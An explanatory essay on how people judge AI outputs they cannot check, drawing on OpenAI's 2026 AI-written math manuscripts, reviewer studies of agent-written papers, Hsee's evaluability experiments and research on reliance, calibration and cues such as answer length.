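# How people judge AI outputs they cannot check

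## What it means to judge an answer one cannot check

People who use or supervise AI systems often have to judge work whose quality they cannot check. A patient reads a chatbot's advice about a drug, a programmer looks over code that a model has written, and a paid labeller grades two answers to a question of tax law. Each is an overseer, a person who must accept, reject or grade an AI output. Overseers judge by attributes, which are single qualities such as correctness, completeness or safety, but they can see no sign of many of these. Psychologists have studied how people read unfamiliar numbers, economists have studied markets in which buyers cannot tell good service from bad, and computer scientists have run experiments in which people take advice from a machine. Their work bears on whether overseers judge better or worse when they have reference information, such as an average, a rival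 answer or a benchmark score (a system's result on a fixed set of test questions).

The problem arose on a large scale in mathematics in October 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased internal model had largely written. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they fell into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a translation into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean translation could contain errors.

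Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three less than 24 hours after posting them. A sign error had broken the central argument of one, and the other two relied on the first one's construction. OpenAI revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through thirty of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were notable and found only one that Lean had verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible, by a colleague's account in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

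In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI-written papers graded by people who already knew the research questions well. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each question to an AI agent, a model that works through many steps on its own with tools. The agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and open access to the web to produce a paper fit for a top conference. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

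The reviewers rejected both papers. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers thought the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled and the evidence didn't support the conclusions. Repeating the test on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had their own solution, which they may have favored. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but consider the papers too clearly poor for it to have mattered much.

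The mathematicians and the reviewers of the agents' papers faced different obstacles. A proof is either valid or not, but the mathematicians lacked time and a readable text. The reviewers also complained of dense, unclear writing, but they had days for the review and had worked on the same question for months. They lacked a procedure that certifies a paper as good research, and none exists. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where criteria are clear and experts reliably agree, to fuzzy, where reasonable experts may differ. Proving a mathematical result is one of its examples of a crisp task. That description is fair, but it doesn't much help a number theorist who has thirty unrefereed manuscripts to check. Conversely, deciding whether a photograph contains a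 bus is fuzzy, since nobody can write down the criteria, yet anyone can do it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is also systematically wrong. They look to scalable oversight, methods by which a less capable judge can supervise a more capable system, as one possible remedy.

### Hidden values and unreadable values

An overseer may be unable to judge an output for two different reasons. The overseer may have no way to find out the output's true value on an attribute, which is a problem of verifiability. Or the overseer may be given the value but be unable to tell how good it is, which is a problem of evaluability, a term from the psychologist Christopher Hsee's experiments in the 1990s.

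A proof of uncertain correctness is a pure case of low verifiability. Readers would understand a verdict that the proof was wrong, but they have no infallible referee to give them one. "This model scores 62 on benchmark X" presents the opposite problem, because the value is known but most people can't tell whether it is good or bad. Outsiders have the same difficulty with the marks that the original authors gave in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which were 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. They need to be told that both marks mean clear rejection, since a 2 might be a respectable pass on another scale.

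Both difficulties can arise at once. Suppose a labeller has to grade a legal memorandum for completeness but cannot tell which precedents it omits. Even if a lawyer told her that it covers 70% of the relevant ones, she would not know whether that is careless work or about what a good junior lawyer manages.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A scale helps someone who has a value but cannot interpret it, while someone who cannot find the value needs evidence about the particular answer, such as a test, a check of the sources, or a review by an expert who has the time. It is easy to mistake a scale for such evidence. For example, a company that prints a benchmark score beside its chatbot, with a bar chart of competitors' scores, makes the score easier to interpret. But the score describes the system as a whole, so it leaves the user no better able to tell whether a particular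 answer is correct.

Some attributes of a single output are also easier to check than others. A Lean formalisation can largely settle whether a result follows, but, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out, it cannot establish that the result is new or that the question was worth asking. The formalisation may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the code does not correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Readers who took the Lean code as verification of the paper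 would have been mistaken about what the computer had checked.

### Search, experience and credence

Economists studied the problem of hidden quality long before chatbots existed. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, such as the cut of a dress, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience qualities, such as the taste of tinned tuna, which a buyer discovers only through use. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even after use, or can judge only at considerable further expense. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the surgeon removed a diseased organ or a healthy one, and so cannot tell from the result whether the operation was needed.

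An AI answer usually has some qualities that users can see at once, some that they discover by using it, and some that they may never discover. Users can see the length of a piece of code, its comments and its language, and they soon find out whether it runs and does the job. But they may never learn that it contains a security hole if no attacker looks for one, or they may learn this only years later, after it has done serious damage. Medical advice is even harder to judge, because many patients recover after bad advice and some decline after good advice. One person's outcome is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a chatbot's advice.

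Whether an attribute is a search quality or a credence quality depends on who is asking and what resources they have. A mathematician with a working Lean file can run the checker, so logical validity is close to a search quality for them. For a journalist writing about the same theorem, it is a credence quality and will remain one. Darby and Karni's clause about expense is important because few AI outputs are uncheckable in principle, but many would take a particular user so much time, effort or money to check that using the AI would be pointless.

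The analogy fails in one respect, because in the standard credence market the seller knows what the buyer does not. A mechanic knows whether the gearbox needed replacing, and the economic problem is keeping him honest. With AI outputs, often nobody in the transaction knows, so the seller's honesty, though welcome, does not solve the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished. It wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". After hearing from experts, OpenAI counted at least five of its ten attempts as likely correct, but experts had by then judged wrong one that it had earlier been confident in, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported.

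### A scale, a prior and a rival

An overseer can use reference information for three purposes, and much confusion comes from treating information that serves one purpose as if it served another.

Comparison scores can help readers interpret a result. A score of 62 looks poor if the leading systems get 98 and random guessing gets 50, but remarkable if the best previous system got 20 and human specialists get 65. These comparisons make the score easier to evaluate, but they don't help readers verify it.

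A system's track record can supply a prior, a starting estimate of how likely its next answer is to be right. If a system has answered 80 of 100 comparable questions correctly and nothing distinguishes the next question, 80% is a sensible first guess. The estimate depends heavily on which questions count as comparable, as the October manuscripts show. After one day, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722, about 0.4%, but that counts only the fatal errors somebody had already found. It is therefore a minimum error rate, and doesn't justify starting from a presumption above 99% that any given manuscript is sound. In First Proof, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and two survived expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. That suggests a prior of 20%, but from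 a tiny sample of older models on different problems.

The true figure for the unformalised manuscripts is presumably far from both. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, as Infobae reported. Those failures would help an overseer estimate how often the model succeeds. The 722 manuscripts are a poor basis for that estimate because they are a selection of successes. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they are the ones OpenAI judged significant enough to publish.

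Finally, reference information can supply a rival answer to compare with the output. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had exceptionally good rival answers in their own finished papers on the same questions. Most overseers have weaker ones. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked ChatGPT about the October results, and it described at least one of the prominent ones as "a serious hallucination". This is a rival verdict, but its correctness is hidden too. When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the overseer has a reason to look harder but still doesn't know which to reject. When they agree, the agreement is less reassuring if the two sources tend to make the same mistakes.

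### Measuring how well people judge

To find out whether any of this helps, researchers need a way to score the overseer. Asking people how much they trust a system is not enough, because a person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with a given piece of advice. It defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice.

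Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and two overseers go through all of them.

| Overseer | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 78 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 80 |
| Strict | 62 | 18 | 2 | 18 | 80 |

Both overseers decide correctly 80 times out of 100, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would rank them equal, even though they make opposite errors. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that an overseer accepts as right, is 90% (18 of 20) for the lenient overseer and 10% (2 of 20) for the strict one. But the strict overseer shows more underreliance, rejecting 22.5% of the right answers (18 of 80), compared with 2.5% (2 of 80) for the lenient one.

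Which overseer is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times the harm of discarding a right one, the lenient overseer's mistakes add up to 182 units of harm (18 × 10 + 2) and the strict overseer's to 38 (2 × 10 + 18). If discarding a right answer does ten times the harm instead, the totals are swapped. The strict overseer is clearly the better choice for checking drug doses, and the lenient one is probably better for checking suggested newsletter titles.

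Someone who accepted all 100 answers in the table unread would also make 80 correct decisions. Of the 96 answers the lenient overseer accepts, 81% are right, which is barely better than the 80% in the full set. Of the 64 the strict overseer accepts, 97% are right. Raees and Papangelis warn that a user of a highly accurate system can perform well merely by complying with it. They prefer to define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. By that standard the strict overseer is a much better judge, even though the two have the same accuracy.

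Calibration is another separate matter. It means that expressed confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so about 90% of the answers someone gives a 90% chance of being right should turn out right. An overseer who said "80%" of every answer in the example would be perfectly calibrated, but her ratings would not help sort right answers from wrong ones. The strict overseer sorts well but could still be badly calibrated. Half of the 36 answers she rejects are right, so if she says she is nearly certain that each is wrong, she is far too confident, even though her decisions stay the same. The same test applies to AI systems when they attach a confidence to their answers.

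All these measures require knowing which answers were right. Experimenters therefore usually choose questions with settled answers, and they mostly recruit people without special knowledge. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Results from such experiments can be applied only with some caution to an expert judging an unrefereed proof. For fuzzy attributes, such as a paper's quality, it is uncertain even which column of the table an answer belongs in. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. An overseer of AI-written research who "wrongly" accepted a paper may, in a fair number of cases, have disagreed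 with one committee and agreed with another.

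## How reference points turn a number into a judgment

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) proposed an account of how people deal with values that they know but cannot interpret. He began with a puzzle about prices. People sometimes offer more for one item than for another when they see both, but less for it when each person sees only one. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) then described in more detail what people need to know before they can interpret a value.

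Hsee and colleagues use the term "evaluability information" for knowledge that helps a person place a number between bad and good, such as the attribute's neutral value, its best and worst values, and its distribution. Whether an attribute is hard to evaluate therefore depends on the person and the occasion. An admissions officer can judge a test score that her neighbour can't. Understanding the number isn't enough to judge it. Hsee and colleagues imagine a traveller who learns that a hotel room abroad costs $50 a night. He knows what $50 is worth, but he can't say whether the room is cheap unless he knows what other hotels there charge. Attributes with only two possible values are usually easy to evaluate, since anyone who hears that an accountant has no licence knows that having one would be better.

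The theory applies where people care about an attribute and know whether more or less of it is better. Accuracy meets both conditions, but the length of an answer often doesn't, because a longer answer may be more thorough or merely padded.

### Flat, stepped and sloping

Suppose two business school applicants differ only in their scores on the GMAT, an admissions test. One has 610 and the other 590. Anyone who sees both files will rank the 610 higher, even someone who has never heard of the test. In separate evaluation, each person sees and rates only one of the files. Hsee and colleagues describe three possible relations between score and rating in this case, depending on what the raters know.

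If raters know only that higher is better, the line relating scores to ratings is flat. They can't tell whether 590 or 610 is a good score, so on average they rate both applicants as roughly neutral, though individual ratings may vary a lot. Such complete ignorance is rare, because even people who know nothing about the GMAT will guess from other tests that a score of 0 is bad. The line therefore usually slopes up a little.

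If raters know the average score and treat it as neutral, the relation between score and rating is close to a step at the average. If the average is 500, both applicants count as good and get similar ratings, but if it is 600, one counts as good and the other as bad. The real curve is probably S-shaped, because people assume that 601 is barely better than 600 and that 700 is much better.

If raters know the worst and best values, the relation is a slope, and the slope is steeper when the range is narrower. The simplest way to express this is to give each score x a position between 0 and 1:

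position = (x − worst) / (best − worst)

On a range from 550 to 650, a score of 610 sits at 60/100 = 0.6 and a score of 590 at 40/100 = 0.4, a gap of 0.2. On a range from 400 to 800, the same scores sit at 210/400 = 0.525 and 190/400 = 0.475, a gap of 0.05, which is a quarter as large. Real ratings are unlikely to follow this linear formula exactly, because people tend to treat the middle of a range as neutral. The middle of both ranges is 600, which falls between the two scores, so people may react to the gap more strongly than the formula implies.

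In a 1992 survey, Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that the plan would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average offers barely changed, at $80, $78 and $88. Hsee and colleagues think respondents had no idea what counts as a large number of dead birds. This explanation came after the fact, but it implies that people who see several quantities should respond to them more strongly. Frederick and Fischhoff found this in 1998 when the same respondents valued goods of several sizes.

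### One applicant in twelve versions

Hsee and colleagues tested the three curves on 294 students at a large university in the American Midwest. Each student imagined working in an admissions office and rated the potential of Jane, a foreign applicant who had taken an invented test called the Academic Potential Exam. Ratings ran from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). The researchers told all the students that the exam was a good measure of potential, that higher scores were better and that students in Jane's country were on average as intelligent as Americans.

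The researchers varied two things. Jane's score was 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Students also learned either nothing about the distribution of scores, or that the average was 1,250, or that the worst score was 1,100 and the best 1,400. Each student saw one of the twelve combinations, which works out at about 25 students for each. These were the average ratings:

| What students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
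|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the distribution | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average (1,250) | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst (1,100) and best (1,400) | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew nothing about the distribution rated the highest score only 0.71 points above the lowest, and no two of their four ratings differed by a statistically significant amount. Those who knew the average split the scores into two groups. Their rating of Jane rose by 1.69 between 1,200 and 1,300, which are on either side of the average, but by only 0.15 between 1,100 and 1,200 and 0.44 between 1,300 and 1,400. Students who knew the range gave every score a significantly different rating, and the largest jump was again between 1,200 and 1,300.

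The ratings fit the theory well, though the design somewhat favored the range condition. In two of its four versions, students saw either the worst or the best possible score, and the large difference between their ratings of those scores is easy to explain without the theory. The ratings of 1,200 and 1,300 are better evidence because neither score is at an end of the range. They differed by 2.54 for students who knew the range and by 0.34 for those who knew nothing.

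The study cannot establish that the bottom row shows the best judgment, because Jane did not exist and so had no correct rating. Reference information made the students more sensitive to the score, which improves their judgment only if the score should carry that much weight. The researchers had vouched for the exam, but an overseer who reads an AI system's benchmark score usually has no such assurance.

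Ratings may also reflect how people use the scale more than how much they value what they are rating. In a finding discussed in *Gamble evaluation and evoked reference sets*, people find a chance of winning $9 only moderately attractive, but other people rate the same bet much higher when it includes a chance of losing 5 cents, which makes it strictly worse. McKenzie and Sher argue that the two bets bring to mind different sets of bets for comparison, and that this affects how people use the rating scale more reliably than how much they value the bet. Another explanation is that the small loss makes $9 easier to evaluate. If McKenzie and Sher are right, Jane's 8.30 might likewise mean "near the top of the range I was given" and be a poor guide to how much the student would stake on her. This objection applies less to prices, since a dollar means the same in every condition.

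### When the order reverses

In joint evaluation, people see two or more options side by side, and comparing them helps people judge how good each number is. This produces the preference reversals that Hsee set out to explain. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White reported an early case in 1992, in which people judged settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw the options together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each, but 71% rated the equal split higher when they saw the options one at a time.

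Hsee reproduced the pattern with two second-hand music dictionaries. He asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors with between $10 and $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered about $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. Students who saw only one offered more for the smaller dictionary, about $24 compared with $20 for the larger.

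Hsee argues that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Someone who sees one dictionary therefore prices it mostly by its condition, while someone who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries. The overall reversal was highly significant, but the gap in separate evaluation was not significant by itself, since chance would produce one that large about one time in ten.

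Hsee ran a study of hiring that measured how hard each attribute was to evaluate, so that he would not be deciding this after seeing the prices. In it, 112 students set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a computer language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who judged a single candidate also rated how clear an idea they had of what each number meant, on a scale from 1 to 4. Grades scored 3.7 and programming experience 2.1. Hsee and colleagues report that students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered the experienced programmer $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700.

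If the explanation is right, an experimenter should be able to produce or remove a reversal by changing what people know. Hsee did both. He used tags from two televisions, one with a clarity rating of 90 and a warranty rating of 9, the other with ratings of 40 and 18. Some of his 98 students saw both tags and others saw only one. At first they knew only that higher was better on both ratings. Both groups offered more for the clearer set, although the difference was not significant among students who saw only one. Hsee then told the students that the warranty rating was the warranty's length in months. Those who saw both sets still offered more for the clearer one, but those who saw only one now offered more for the set with the longer warranty.

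The difference in separate evaluation was again weak, and every student answered the two versions in the same order. The overall reversal was still significant, which suggests that more explanation does not always improve judgment. The students had learned something true and relevant about one attribute, and they gave it more weight because they still did not understand the other.

To remove a reversal, Hsee used two CD changers, machines that hold several discs. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%. The other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All 202 students learned that distortion measures sound quality and that less is better. Half also learned that most models range from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst), which puts the two machines at 0.9 and 0.2 on the formula above. These were the average prices they were willing to pay:

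| What students knew about distortion | How they judged | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less is better | Jointly | $228 | $204 |
| Less is better | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| Less is better, and the range | Jointly | $222 | $186 |
| Less is better, and the range | Separately | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, people valued the 20-disc machine, which had the poorer sound, at $44 more than the 5-disc machine in separate evaluation and $24 less in joint evaluation. With the range, they valued the 5-disc machine more in both. Almost all of the change came from the 20-disc machine's price in separate evaluation, which fell by $79, while the 5-disc machine's rose by only $10. The range mainly let people see that a poor value was poor, and it did so without making them experts. Their rating of how well they understood the distortion figure rose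 only from 1.98 to 2.53 out of 4, still well below the 3.2 or so for disc capacity.

These studies leave open which of two conflicting judgments is better, since somebody might reasonably care more about a tidy cover than about extra entries. Hsee (1998) avoided this problem by making one option better in every way that should matter. In one study, one vendor served 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup and another served 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup. People who saw only one serving would pay more for the overfilled cup, which held less ice cream. In another study, people who saw only one dinnerware set would pay more for 24 intact pieces than for a set with those same 24 pieces plus 7 more intact ones and 9 broken ones. When people saw both options, they would pay more for the larger serving and the larger set. Separate evaluation was clearly worse here, because people would pay more for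 the option with less ice cream or fewer usable dishes.

That result has held up fairly well. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated the 1998 experiments in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a summary of the work for a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), gives a sample of 403 and effect sizes for three of the studies. In separate evaluation, the original effects were 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 standard deviations, and the new ones were 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76. Support was weaker for the unsurprising half of the pattern, that people who see both options prefer the larger one. This matters for the theory because preferences reverse only if both halves hold.

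Comparing two options can also change how good each seems without changing which seems better. Hsee and France Leclerc found that good products seemed less attractive when shown side by side, while poor products seemed more attractive. *Weighing the Options*, Chicago Booth's account of their six experiments, describes the effect for products that people already consider better than average. Side-by-side comparison is therefore a somewhat unreliable guide to how good each option is, even when it correctly shows which is better. The same may be true when people rate AI answers side by side.

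### How sensitive people expect to be

*General Evaluability Theory* (Hsee and Zhang, 2010) extends these findings to explain when people react differently to different values of something they care about. It identifies three factors. The first is the mode of evaluation, which can be joint or separate. The second is knowledge of the attribute's range, average and distribution. The third is the nature of the attribute, because people have a built-in sense of some quantities. People find a 5°C room unpleasantly cold without knowing any average temperatures, but they have no such sense of a diamond's size.

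An overseer who sees a single benchmark score or error rate needs knowledge to judge it, as someone judging a diamond does. According to *When Is More Better?*, an earlier account of the same problem, people also respond less to magnitude when they judge by feeling than when they calculate. The theory also suggests a way to measure evaluability, which *On the Evaluability of Effort* applies to judgments of how hard a task is. That paper treats a difference between single and joint judgments as a sign that people cannot evaluate the quantity consistently.

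The theory's other main claim is that people mispredict how sensitive they or others will be, because they usually predict with several possibilities in view, while the person who lives with the outcome sees only one. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine selling a published book of their own poems on campus. One group considered four possible sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them on a scale from 1 to 9. Their average predictions were 3.34 for 80 copies, 6.26 for 160 and 8.54 for 240. Other students considered only one figure each, and their average ratings for the same three figures were 7.14, 7.57 and 7.86, which did not differ significantly.

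Students who compared the possibilities expected the step from 80 to 240 copies sold to add 5.2 points of happiness, but the same step added only 0.72 points among those who didn't compare. Hsee and Zhang expected a different result for the step from no copies to 80, because selling nothing is bad by anyone's standard. They predicted that people would overestimate the effect of a difference only when both values fall on the same side of a reference point.

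Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated this experiment and one other with 824 people from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. The poem-book result replicated, and people again did not overestimate the difference in happiness between 0 and 80 copies. The other experiment, in which people worked through lists of positive or negative words, did not replicate. People who compared a list of 10 words with a list of 25 did not consistently overestimate the difference in happiness. The original word-list experiment used real experiences, whereas the poem book was imaginary, so the case for misprediction is much stronger for imagined outcomes than for real ones.

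Even so, the poem book suggests that, if the theory holds here, designers of AI products could easily overestimate how much a user's judgment depends on a reliability score. A designer choosing between two ways of reporting reliability will probably look at both, with high and low scores filled in, and see the difference clearly, while the user sees only one score in one format.

### How an average or a range can mislead

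People can easily use an average only to see whether a value is above or below it, without considering by how much. Suppose the average system gets 70% on a coding benchmark, and one overseer reads "82%, average 70%" while another reads "96%, average 70%". Judging by the score study, both will think the system is good and may rate it similarly, even though the first system fails 18 problems in 100 and the second fails 4. Two practically equal systems, at 69% and 71%, could get quite different ratings. The choice of average also matters, since the GMAT scores of 590 and 610 are both good against an average of 500 but would both be bad against an average of 650.

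As the softened step implies, people don't ignore distance altogether. In two experiments, *The Intricate Nature of Evaluability* (2026) varied the size of a quantity, the wording that described it and whether people had a reference point. Evaluations followed the quantity more closely when people had a reference point. They depended strongly on how the quantity compared with that reference point, but its absolute size also had an effect. The reference point did not reduce the effect of positive or negative wording. By analogy, a user who learns the industry average may be better able to interpret "90% correct" and still prefer it to "10% wrong".

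A range has the opposite fault to an average, since it can make trivial differences look large. Suppose the AI systems on a chart score from 88 to 92. Two systems at 89 and 91 are half the range apart, but they are 2% apart on the full scale from 0 to 100. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows whether two points matter for the work at hand.

Yeung and Soman (2005), in *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect*, tested who is susceptible to this by having 120 American undergraduates choose between two handheld computers, one better and more expensive. The pair stayed the same, but the prices and quality of four other models shown with it covered either a narrow or a wide range. Yeung and Soman also varied how easy each attribute was to judge. Some students saw only screen size and memory, while others also saw an overall quality rating. Some had to work out the cost from monthly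 payments, surcharges and free accessories, while others saw a single effective price.

When price was easy to judge and quality hard, the wide range made the difference in quality seem smaller (down from 4.33 to 3.40 on a nine-point scale), and preference for the better machine fell from 6.27 to 4.53. When quality was easy to judge and price hard, the wide range made the difference in price seem smaller, and preference for the better machine rose from 4.73 to 6.27. When both were easy to judge, the range made no real difference. This fits the idea that people use a range mainly when they have no standard of their own. Earlier work by Beattie and Baron had found range effects only for unfamiliar things.

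When both attributes were hard to judge, the wide range was expected to shrink both perceived differences. The averages moved in that direction, but the change was not statistically significant, and Yeung and Soman had no explanation. The experiment may have been too small to detect the effect, with about 15 students in each condition.

A range can also make little difference to people who already have a standard. Nowlis and Simonson asked people about a $139 Goldstar microwave and a $179 Panasonic. People who chose between them favoured the Goldstar, while people who rated them favoured the Panasonic. Telling people that microwaves cost between $99 and $299 did not reduce this discrepancy. Hsee and colleagues point out that most people know roughly what a microwave costs, and they think such a wide range might even make the $40 gap seem less important.

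AI benchmark scores are usually percentages, which seem to come with their own range, from 0 to 100. Hsee and colleagues suspect that this makes proportions seductive. They imagine one programme that saves 20% of 50,000 endangered birds and another that saves 80% of 5,000. They predict that the second would get more support if each person saw only one programme, even though it saves 4,000 birds and the first saves 10,000. Similarly, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues had found in 1997 that a plan to save a fixed number of lives got more support when fewer lives were at risk.

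The range from 0 to 100 may also be the wrong scale for judging a score. On the two scales suggested earlier, a score of 62 is either 25% of the way from random guessing to the leading systems, (62 − 50)/(98 − 50) = 0.25, or about 93% of the way from the best previous system to human specialists, (62 − 20)/(65 − 20) ≈ 0.93. An overseer who sees only "62%" cannot tell which scale to use and may settle for "a bit above half".

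This application to AI is an inference from experiments, mostly on students, about exam scores, household goods and imaginary book sales. The replications by Anvari and colleagues and by Vonasch and colleagues did not repeat the score, dictionary or CD-changer studies. The inference is reasonable for a user reading an unfamiliar score, because the task is nearly the same as rating Jane. It is weaker for specialists, who may already know the benchmark's range and typical results.

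It is also harder to extend to single answers, which often come with no number for the attribute that matters. van Osselaer's *Interattribute evaluation theory* proposes that people who lack a reference value on one attribute may use the same option's value on another. The Dr. Fox studies in education research are an older and closer parallel. Students in these studies gave higher ratings to polished lecturers who said little of substance than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. Herbert Marsh suggested in 1984 that students have enough experience to judge a lecturer's expressiveness in isolation, but lack a comparable frame of reference for content. He predicted that their ratings would follow content more closely if they compared a lecture that had plenty of it with one that had little. A user who reads one fluent answer from a chatbot is in much the same position as those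 students.

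## What people look at when they cannot check the answer

Students who give high marks to a polished lecture with little content appear to judge the speaker's manner, even though the form asks about the teaching. In 2002 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed a general explanation for such mistakes, which they called attribute substitution. People who face a hard question often answer an easier, related one, usually without noticing. Kahneman and Frederick expected this to happen when the attribute people are asked to judge doesn't come readily to mind, a related one does, and they don't correct their first impression.

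One of their examples is a 1988 survey in which Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated among students who answered the happiness question first, but among those who answered the dating question first, the correlation was 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. These students seem to have judged their lives as a whole by their love lives, which the first question had brought to mind.

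An overseer who can't verify an answer may estimate its correctness from its length or tone, whereas Hsee's students had a number they couldn't interpret. Length and tone are substituted cues, easily seen features that people judge in place of the one they mean to judge. An overseer who uses them may sincerely believe she has judged correctness.

People also rely on what is easy to see when they could check an answer but checking is laborious. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, look for ten kinds of error in language models' answers. Other crowdworkers gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer, which are easy to spot, lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

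The researchers also mixed in some answers written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers formed a general impression first and let it influence how they judged each kind of error.

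### Length

To show that people rely on a cue, an experimenter has to change the cue and keep the answer the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark ranging from school to professional level, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions with answers from a version of GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the experiment was mainly about how people judge answers.

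The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's own confidence, which users normally don't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it picked. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

They measured calibration by sorting the estimates into bands and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

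calibration error = sum over bands of (share of estimates in the band) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose 60 of 100 confidence estimates are around 90%, the other 40 are around 50%, and half of the answers in each band are right. Confidence is 0.4 higher than accuracy in the first band and equal to it in the second, so the average error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The study also measured how well people sort right answers from wrong ones, using how often a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

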